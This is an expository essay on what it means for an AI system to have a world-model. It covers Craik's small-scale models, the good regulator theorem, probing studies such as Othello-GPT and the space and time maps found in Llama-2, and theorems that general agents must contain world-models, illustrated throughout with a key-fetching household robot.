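# What it means for an artificial system to have a world-model of beliefs, imagery and hypotheticals

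## What people mean by a world-model

A world-model is the part of a system that represents how the world is, how it works and how it might be. Psychologists were writing about such models in people and animals before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. "World-model" is now also applied to video generators, robot planners and patterns that researchers find inside language models, and its users disagree on what it means.

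Suppose a household robot has to fetch a key. It believes the key is in the drawer, so it heads there. On the way it pictures the drawer open with the key at the front, although its camera shows the drawer closed. It also works out that if the key is in a coat instead, it should go to the hall and check the pockets. Each of these involves a representation, an inner state that stands for something, correctly or incorrectly. The state's content is what it represents, as distinct from the circuitry that carries it. Of the three contents, the robot relies only on that of its belief about the drawer. The open drawer is imagery, which has the form of perception but does not come from present input. The key in the coat is a hypothetical, which the robot supposes to see what follows.

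Such a robot raises four questions. What must it contain to count as having a world-model? What kinds of content can the model hold, and how does a supposition about the coat stay separate from a belief about it? Does the robot have one model or several? What makes the contents true or false, given that nobody would call the robot mistaken merely for imagining an open drawer?

### From Craik to learned models

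The modern idea of a world-model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives before committing to one. He described reasoning as three steps: a person translates an external process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events, for example by building a bridge from a design.

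Machines in Craik's day already did something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that follows the height of the water at a given place. Craik considered it a model of the tide, though it looks nothing like one, because it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects under consideration. He added that any such model is bound to break down somewhere because it is a different thing from its original.

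Craik offered this as a hypothesis. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that modelling is a necessary part of control. They call anything that acts to hold outcomes steady against disturbance a regulator, such as an airport control tower. Let S be the events in the system, R the regulator's responses, and Z the outcomes that S and R jointly produce. Regulation is best when the entropy H(Z), a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, is as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest regulator to reach this minimum follows a mapping h: S → R, which gives each event in the system exactly one response. The proof is that if a regulator sometimes answered the same event with responses that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by using one of them more often. If the responses all led to the same outcome, the extra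 ones would be unnecessary, so the simplest regulator would use only one.

The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. A device that merely copied that state to its output would count as a model. Similarly, a robot that could see through furniture would "model" the flat just by reaching for whatever it saw. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the result covers only some good regulators, since Conant and Ashby allowed that needlessly complex ones might do equally well without being models. Even so, the slogan has lasted in control theory and cognitive science.

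Early AI programmers wrote world-models by hand. According to *Business World Model* (2026), Fikes and Nilsson in 1971 encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, so that a program could plan by searching through the state changes these operators allowed. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a hand-built world of blocks to answer questions about objects on a table. Such models could not cope with more realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, asserting that "the world is its own best model". A robot built on that principle would look in a drawer again rather than consult a stored record of its contents.

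The alternative was to have machines learn their models. Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from 1990 and 1991, an agent learned from experience what its actions led to, then practised on the learned model as well as in the world. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) applied the approach to large neural networks.

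### Networks, probes and latent states

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. In training by prediction, an algorithm has the network predict a missing or following piece of data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video, then adjusts the weights to make that prediction slightly better. Repeating this over enough data produces a good predictor, but the procedure doesn't specify what, if anything, the network represents in order to predict well.

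To find out, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect some property from a network's activations. For example, they could train a probe to tell from the activations of the robot's network alone whether the drawer is open. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network might not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with an activation edit. They change the activations so that the probe's output changes from "closed" to "open", and watch whether the robot still pulls at the handle.

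A network might contain a latent state, which is a compressed description of a situation. Nobody observes this description directly. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a drawer to explain how much detail it must keep. A description used to predict whether the drawer will open can omit the texture but must preserve the possibility that a latch is holding the drawer shut. A description used to answer new questions about how the drawer looks may need far more detail. A network might also contain a generative model, which produces expected observations from a hypothesis about their causes. Given the hypothesis that the drawer is open and the key is at the front, it produces the view a camera would have.

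### Three uses of the term

In reinforcement learning, a world-model is usually a trained simulator, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Ha and Schmidhuber's is the standard example. They recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing game with an agent that steered at random, then trained one network to compress each frame into a latent state of 32 numbers. A second network learned P(z<sub>t+1</sub> | a<sub>t</sub>, z<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>), the probability of the next latent state given the action, the present latent state and a running memory of earlier steps. Such a simulator can take its own predictions as input. For a second game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside what they called its "dream" and then moved it to the actual game.

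People who study the insides of language models tend instead to mean a structure that appears in a network trained for another purpose. We can call this an inner map. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines it by a simple function from the network's activations to some feature of the world, with extra conditions to rule out trivial cases. One of the paper's examples is a network that Radford and colleagues described in 2017. It had learned only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, yet the activation of one of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and did so as well as the best purpose-built methods of the time.

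In its widest use, the term covers everything a system takes to be true about the world and itself. For the robot, this would include where the key is, but also whose it is, that the key's owner is in a hurry, and that the robot's own gripper is weak. Among recent authors, Worden (2026) comes closest to this use. He argues in *AI and World Models* that a world-model has to include the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, because an AI's actions have unforeseen effects on people as much as on objects.

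A system can meet one of these descriptions and fail the others. The neuron in the review network is an inner map of a reviewer's mood, but it does not predict how any action would change that mood, and it is hardly a whole outlook on the world. The racing simulator predicts what follows from an action, but it had information only about frames and steering, not about reward. Good prediction does not guarantee an inner map either. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. They note that Ha and Schmidhuber's system also need not contain a world-model in their sense. SHRDLU is the converse case. Its programmers supplied everything it took to be true about its blocks, so it had no trained simulator and no network in which anyone could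 look for a map.

Maps and simulators both help a user answer questions, and Jacob Andreas of MIT ranks models by the questions they can help answer. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, illustrates his ranking with the solar system. A look-up table returns only stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, which has moving parts, shows the planets' relative positions at different times. Only a simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent more massive. Two people who disagree about whether a network "has a world-model" may be thinking of different levels of this ranking.

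*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes a similar distinction between explicit models, which an agent runs forward to plan, and implicit models, which capture regularities but have no separate part that anyone could run.

### Where the definitions of 2026 disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they want world-models for different purposes. A vision researcher may judge a world-model by how good its generated frames look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that, as a result, each can report strong progress that the other has no way to compare with other results.

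Definitions of a world-model differ most plainly in whether they require actions. In *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), a world-model captures how an environment changes and how the change depends on what the agent does. *WorldFoundry*, by Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026), has a stricter definition, in which a generative world-model maintains a persistent state, changes it when someone intervenes, and revises it when new observations come in. If a robot shuts a drawer, looks away and looks back, the drawer must still be shut in the model. Tian, Hou and colleagues hold that visual plausibility is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a persistent state. The definition in Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is much broader. It includes any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics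 and supports understanding, prediction or decisions, so a network trained only on videos could qualify.

Both sides have a point. The robot's plan for the coat depends on predicting the effects of its own movements, but its belief that the key is in the drawer does not. A definition that required such predictions would exclude that belief from the world-model unless the robot used it in a simulation.

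A second dispute is whether a world-model must model the physical world. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), defines a world-model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources, though it uses "world model" and "physical world model" interchangeably. Zeng, Hua and colleagues, in *OpenWorldLib* (2026), require perception, simulation of the results of actions, and long-term memory. They exclude text-to-video generation because it lacks rich perceptual input, and code generation and web search because these typically lack such input and do not involve understanding the physical world. By contrast, Worden includes social and mental worlds, and *Business World Model* applies the term to a model of a company. Mitchell adds that people also form models of imaginary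 worlds, such as those of fantasy novels.

Restricting world-models to the physical world looks more like a research priority than a finding about representation. Zeng and colleagues set aside talking-avatar videos partly because they serve mainly as entertainment, but how the videos are used does not settle what the system that makes them represents. If a robot represents who owns the coat in the hall, there is no obvious reason to put that fact in a different category from the coat's position.

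Researchers also disagree about which part of a system to call a world-model. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), sort current systems by their output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, a simulator outputs the state of a scene, with geometry and physics that other programs can compute on, and a planner outputs actions. A renderer could produce a flawless video of the drawer front without representing any space behind it. The Shanghai team objects that a single inner model could yield pixels, states or actions depending on the query, so a list of outputs doesn't define that model. World Labs had already described the three functions as projections of one underlying understanding and said it expected them to merge. The robot with the key may use the same representation of the flat to picture the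 open drawer, make its forecast about the coat and decide to walk to the hall, in which case sorting by output would count one model three times.

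## A world-model as a map inside the network

An experimenter can easily conclude that a network contains an inner map when it doesn't, because a complex enough calculation can extract almost any fact from the network's thousands of activations. Li and colleagues therefore set conditions that an experimenter can check one at a time. The conditions cover how a network represents the present state of the world, not whether it can predict the effects of actions.

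### The definition

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a living room in all its detail. A camera turns the state of the room into an image, a step they call the observation function, α. A network then turns the image into motor commands. To examine the network, we split it at some layer into two parts. The first, f<sub>1</sub>, computes activations from the image, and the second, f<sub>2</sub>, computes the motor commands from those activations.

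We can now find the vacuum's position on a floor plan in two ways. A person can look at the room and mark the position, which gives the description φ<sub>1</sub>. Alternatively, we can let the camera take its image, run f<sub>1</sub>, and apply a readout g to the resulting activations. The network contains a map of the vacuum's position if both ways give the same answer whatever the state of the room:

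φ<sub>1</sub> = g ∘ f<sub>1</sub> ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right applies first. Real networks are rarely exact, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. The same scheme fits the network trained on Amazon reviews:

| Part of the scheme | Robot vacuum | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | A living room | Reviewers and their moods |
| Observation, α | A camera | The writing and collecting of reviews |
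| Input | An image | The text of a review |
| Readout, g | A simple function of the activations | The activation of one neuron |
| Description, φ<sub>1</sub> | The vacuum's position on a floor plan | A person's judgement of the reviewer's mood |
| Output | Motor commands | The next character |

### Conditions that rule out trivial maps

Both g and φ<sub>1</sub> must be simple. Otherwise we could pick any readout and define the description as whatever it produces, and the two routes would agree by construction. A powerful readout could also compute the vacuum's position from activations that were just a copy of the camera image, even though the network would have contributed nothing. Researchers therefore usually restrict g to a linear function, which is a weighted sum of activations, or to a single neuron or a very small network. It is harder to say when a description of the real world is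 simple. Li and colleagues suggest descriptions that people can understand, and admit that this is vague.

A simple readout might also succeed because the fact was already easy to read from the input. Suppose the robot's drawer has a lamp that lights up when the drawer opens, always at the same place in the camera image. One pixel then shows whether the drawer is open. If a probe found this fact in the activations, we would learn only that the network had kept it. Li and colleagues call a map "learned" only if no function as simple as g can extract it directly from the input.

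This condition can exclude even a network that predicts a system's next measurement and seems to have discovered the system, because its input may already contain the system's shape. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that a long enough series of measurements of a single quantity usually contains the shape of the whole system that produced it. For a system with n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive measurements are enough. Li and colleagues give the example of word statistics, where counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography and social structure.

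A similar problem can arise at the output. If engineers train a network to report whether the drawer is open, that fact has to appear somewhere before the output. A map is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the output. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A map might pass all these tests and still have no effect on the output, because f<sub>2</sub> might not use it. A map is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines the entire output. In the review network, Radford and colleagues fixed the mood neuron at zero and got negative text, then fixed it at one and got positive text. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so the map was causal but not causally complete. Li and colleagues expect to find causally complete maps only in networks trained on small artificial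 tasks. In general-purpose systems, they expect at most "local" maps, which work only in some situations.

The lookup table for tic-tac-toe shows why the definition needs several conditions. It would score perfectly on a test based on behaviour alone. If we build it as a network with one neuron for each stored sequence of moves, it also passes the test of a simple readout, because a linear readout can assign each neuron its own board and so recover every position. But it fails the "learned" condition, because an equally simple readout can recover the board from the list of moves. Marks in tic-tac-toe never change, so a square contains a cross exactly when the first player has named it.

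### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then switch colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on many later moves, and the state of the board is not a linear function of the list of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of square names, such as A4. The training data contained no description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model was not repeating memorised games, they retrained it without all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening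 moves. The error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that such results could come from a probe that learned the rules of Othello during its own training. The probe could then find the list of moves in the activations and work out the board, even if Othello-GPT did not represent the board. The same probes fail on an untrained network, which makes this explanation less likely, but editing the activations is a better test.

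Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They repeated this at each layer from the middle of the network upwards, because later layers would otherwise restore the original board. Then they compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, they used positions that no legal game could reach. Errors there fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which memorised games could not explain.

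*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing something call out legal moves during a game, then finding two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the board. Editing an activation is like moving one seed and listening for a different call.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas Othello-GPT represents them as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. The researchers could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The success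 of linear probes largely answers the concern that the probe computes the board itself, since a linear function is too simple to apply the rules of Othello.

The same experiments showed that the map does not explain everything the model does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the model uses several mechanisms side by side.

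Researchers also dispute how tidy the map is. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports that some research suggests such maps are collections of learned rules of thumb rather than clean models like people's. This affects how reliable the map is in unusual positions, but it does not show that there is no map, because the definition doesn't limit how f<sub>1</sub> produces the activations. Another criticism is that probes can pick up accidental correlations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more direct evidence for the map from seven families of language models, using a method intended to avoid this weakness.

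Othello-GPT therefore meets most of the conditions. A linear readout recovers the board from the network, though no linear readout could recover it from the moves alone. The map is emergent because the network outputs a set of likely moves, and different boards can share the same set. The edits show the map is causal, but the late-game results suggest it is not causally complete.

### Maps of space and time

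General language models are harder to test, because their training text describes far more than a board. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for literal maps in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On places not used to train the probes, R² reached 0.91 in the largest model. It was 0.84 for historical figures' death years, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

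These probes could succeed even if the model contained no map. If the activations only indicated which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's location from its own training data and put every town at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. The error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where chance is 0.5. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

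Later work suggests that much of the map comes from simple word statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. Static vectors for particular Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model reached 0.89 to 0.90 on the same places. Some of the clues are indirect, such as the names of eastern places having vectors closer to British spellings like "organising", and those of western places being closer to the names of American universities.

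Barenholtz also found that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average location of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Llama-2's typical error is still smaller, at about 760 km compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. But when Barenholtz left out whole continents, probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average location.

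In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why word statistics contain maps. They consider words whose chance of appearing together depends only on how far apart their meanings are in time or space. May and June, for instance, appear together more often than May and November. They prove that word vectors trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve. A linear probe can recover the position in both cases. They found the same shapes in large language models. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

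These maps plausibly meet the condition of being emergent, because the readouts are simple and the models' task is to predict words rather than coordinates. There is also some evidence that the map of time is causal. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model at different values, the model changed the decade in which it placed a song, a film and a book. Barenholtz does not dispute this kind of evidence, since static vectors have no behaviour to edit.

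The "learned" condition is the main difficulty. Li and colleagues write that more work is needed to show that the maps in language models meet it. Static vectors reproduce much of the map, but they do not quite prove that the condition fails, because the model's input is a name, and the letters of "Lagos" do not contain a latitude. The model had to learn the word statistics from its training text. Static vectors do show that a model can get a rough map without much computation, so probe accuracy alone is poor evidence of anything more sophisticated.

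The maps are also static. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* puts them at the "map" level of Andreas's ranking and suggests that the ability to track who is doing what in a story is closer to the "orrery" level.

### When simple solutions recover the variables behind the data

In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) give a theoretical explanation of why a network trained only to predict would develop a map. They assume that hidden variables produce the data, and ask when a network's representation will match those variables. For the robot, let z<sub>1</sub> be +1 if the drawer is open and −1 if it is closed, and let z<sub>2</sub> be +1 if the light is on and −1 if it is off.

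Accurate prediction doesn't require these particular variables. A network could instead represent z<sub>1</sub> and the product z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, which is +1 when the drawer is open and the light is on, or when the drawer is closed and the light is off. This pair contains exactly the same information, so it supports the same predictions.

The two pairs differ in how hard they make it to answer particular questions. Zhang and colleagues write each function as a sum of products of variables and define its degree as the number of variables in the longest product. "Is the light on?" has degree 1 with the original pair but degree 2 with the alternative pair, because the network must then multiply z<sub>1</sub> by z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> to get z<sub>2</sub>. However, the alternative pair makes the product itself easier to read. Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the network finds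 the solution with the lowest total degree, counting both the representation and the functions that use it.

The result depends on the tasks:

- For a single task, it is never more complex to compute the answer straight from the data than to build a representation first. The network has no reason to develop a map.
- With many tasks, a shared representation is simpler overall once it saves enough across them. A total saving of more than d² is sufficient, where d is the number of hidden variables.
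- If the tasks are a uniformly random selection of all possible functions, every representation that keeps all the information is equally good on average. Each one makes some tasks easier and others harder.
- If the selection gives extra weight to tasks that are simple in terms of the hidden variables, the simplest solution recovers those variables. It may only change their order or their signs, for example by representing "drawer closed" instead of "drawer open".

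The last result, the recovery theorem, holds even if the preference for simple tasks is slight. It offers one reason language models might develop readable maps, since predicting the next word involves many different tasks at once.

The theorem's assumptions are strong, however. It applies in the limit of infinitely many tasks, and to a network that finds the simplest solution. It also requires that the data determine all the hidden variables. A camera image of a closed drawer does not determine whether the key is inside, so the theorem does not cover the robot's belief about the key. A small share of the tasks must require the network to output a hidden variable directly, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is often unnecessary. On those tasks, part of the map is already in the output, which the "emergent" condition excludes.

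Architecture also matters because, if a network's components make simple functions hard to express, the simplest solution for that network may mix the variables together. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed some of the basic functions inside a model that predicted the motion of objects. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the modified one made better predictions for speeds and sizes outside that data.

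### Does tracking the world amount to understanding it?

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world-models, and concluded that the models understand the world to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi reject this inference. They define a world-model as something that tracks objects, their states and the rules for how those states change, and they use three examples from philosophy to argue that understanding requires more than a world-model.

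Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, one domino on the path that signals a divisor never falls. With a model that tracks every domino, we can explain that it stayed up because its neighbours never fell either. The real explanation is that 641 is prime, but a record of falling dominoes doesn't include that fact.

A second example comes from Henri Poincaré, who observed that a person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. A third comes from Karl Popper, who discussed Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Someone could picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Popper held that this person would not understand the theory as a solution to that problem.

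One could reply that a world-model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we can add any state we like, we can explain away every failure, and the theory becomes impossible to falsify. One of the paper's peer reviewers found this circular, objecting that Gupta and Pruthi define world-models narrowly and then conclude that such models are too narrow for understanding.

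The conditions of Li and colleagues make claims about abstract states testable. Suppose a network watches the dominoes and predicts which path will fall. To show that it represents whether the number is prime, a researcher would have to find a simple readout of that fact from its activations and show that no equally simple readout works on the images. Changing "prime" to "not prime" in the activations should also change the prediction. A network could fail any of these tests, so the claim that it has a world-model can still be falsified when that model includes primality.

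The examples from Poincaré and Popper are harder to answer this way, since it is unclear what state would correspond to seeing the point of a proof. But Li and colleagues do not claim that a world-model amounts to understanding. They advise researchers to ask whether a network has a world-model in their sense, which experiments can settle, rather than whether it "understands" its input. Othello-GPT can have a map of the board without understanding Othello, just as a robot could keep track of a key without knowing what keys are for.

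## A world-model as what competent action requires

Looking for an inner map requires access to a network's activations and some idea of what they might represent. Another approach is to argue from the system's abilities without looking inside it. If a robot can achieve enough different goals in a flat, it presumably has information about how the flat works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must learn a world-model. This is not obvious, because engineers have built capable "model-free" agents, which learn to act without a separate simulator.

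They use "world-model" in the simulator sense, to mean any approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with limited error. For every state s, action a and next state s′, the transition probability P is the chance that taking a in s leads to s′.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a flat where the key could fall down a drain and be lost for good.

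The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next time step, or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence ("open the drawer, then take the key") or as alternatives ("find the key or find its owner"). The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each goal and each history of events. In the original theorem, the policy involves no randomness.

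The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible robot would fetch the key 90% of the time, this robot must fetch it at least 72% of the time. Suppose an agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1. Richens and colleagues proved that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most:

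|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Deeper goals and fewer failures both reduce the error, and roughly four times the depth halves it. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals. The bound is looser for rare events, since a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability, and an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still meet the standard.

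### How choices reveal a probability

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which one it pursues. Suppose the robot's drawer sticks and opens on only 70% of pulls. We don't know this figure and want to recover it from the robot's behaviour. We ask the robot to do one of two things:

- flash a green lamp, then pull the handle ten times, with the drawer opening at most k times
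- flash a red lamp, then pull the handle ten times, with the drawer opening more than k times

The robot closes the drawer after each success. It can't influence whether a pull works, so the only decision that matters is which lamp to flash. The best choice depends on k:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
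| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 7, the median number of openings. Dividing by the ten pulls gives an estimate of 0.7. This matches the true value exactly, partly by luck, because ten pulls can only give multiples of 0.1. Each pull adds two steps to the goal and the lamp adds one, so the goal has a depth of 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error below 0.15.

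Now suppose the robot's failure rate is 0.5. It may then choose the less likely option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the other. It can therefore choose either lamp at k = 6 and k = 7, so it could first choose green at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole set of transition probabilities.

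Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked. With the deepest goals tested, its average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. However, these agents had been built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not that model-free agents acquire one.

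### Agents with only immediate goals

The result does not extend to agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about any transition probability.

Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. Suppose the robot has two grippers that open the drawer equally often. Using either one is optimal whether they work 1% or 99% of the time, so we can't infer anything about their success rate from a perfect robot's choice. We can learn more from goals with several steps because they let us compare one pull with a series of pulls.

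### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. A robot that chose its lamp by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, we can still find the switch by checking which lamp the robot chooses more often, but the guarantee is weaker. In an example from the paper, with a true probability of 0.35, 20 trials and a failure rate of 0.2, the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. The new formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.23, compared with 0.12 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

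Surprisingly, the same bound holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks identical and the agent never knows where it is. This is because the goals have no time limit. The agent only has to get the first choice right. After that, it can wander at random and will eventually reach the drawer and pull the handle often enough, perhaps without noticing that it has achieved its goal.

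Cifuentes points out that these goals therefore test whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely, not whether it can move around intelligently. This makes the theorem less informative about ordinary competence than its title suggests. A robot might be excellent at fetching keys but hopeless at questions about ten pulls of a drawer, and we could then conclude nothing about it from the theorem. Everyday tasks involve some judgements of likelihood, such as whether to try the drawer or the coat first. But one such choice shows only which option the robot treats as better, and recovering a precise probability takes many finely graded choices.

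The goals also have to be about the true state of the world. If they were about what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that the environment can be reset, and recover a model of how the agent's observations change.

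Cifuentes also found that simpler goals, with just two alternatives, are enough, although each alternative can still have many steps. The ten-pull goals above combine 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. For instance, suppose a perfect robot prefers betting on three openings in a row to betting on one failure, but prefers betting on one failure to betting on four openings in a row. Then p³ is greater than 1 − p, and p⁴ is less than 1 − p, so p is between 0.68 and 0.72. Richens and colleagues had used goals like this in their experiments. Cifuentes proved that, for agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

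### Uneven competence

The theorem requires the agent to stay within one failure rate on every goal in the set. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires good performance only on average. His proof turns prediction into a series of two-way bets. He concludes that agents which perform well under uncertainty need world-models and, when they can't see everything, a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

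*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single failure rate is a problem. It considers agents that choose their actions from the present state and the goal, without randomness. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which it exceeds that rate. We therefore can't make the estimate as accurate as we like by testing the agent on deeper and deeper goals.

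They instead assess one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and certify the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with its true probability. In one test, an agent had to find its way through a maze with 625 states. When the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took near-optimal routes and unlocked the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. A household robot could similarly have an accurate model of the drawer and a useless one of the coat. But certification requires having the true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance.

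### Histories that lead to the same place

Other research tests whether a model has recovered the states of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered worlds with finitely many states, where each move has exactly one result. In these worlds, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A model that has recovered the states should therefore treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state and differently if they don't.

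Checking that a model's next move is legal isn't enough to show that it has a world-model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states without keeping any record of the board.

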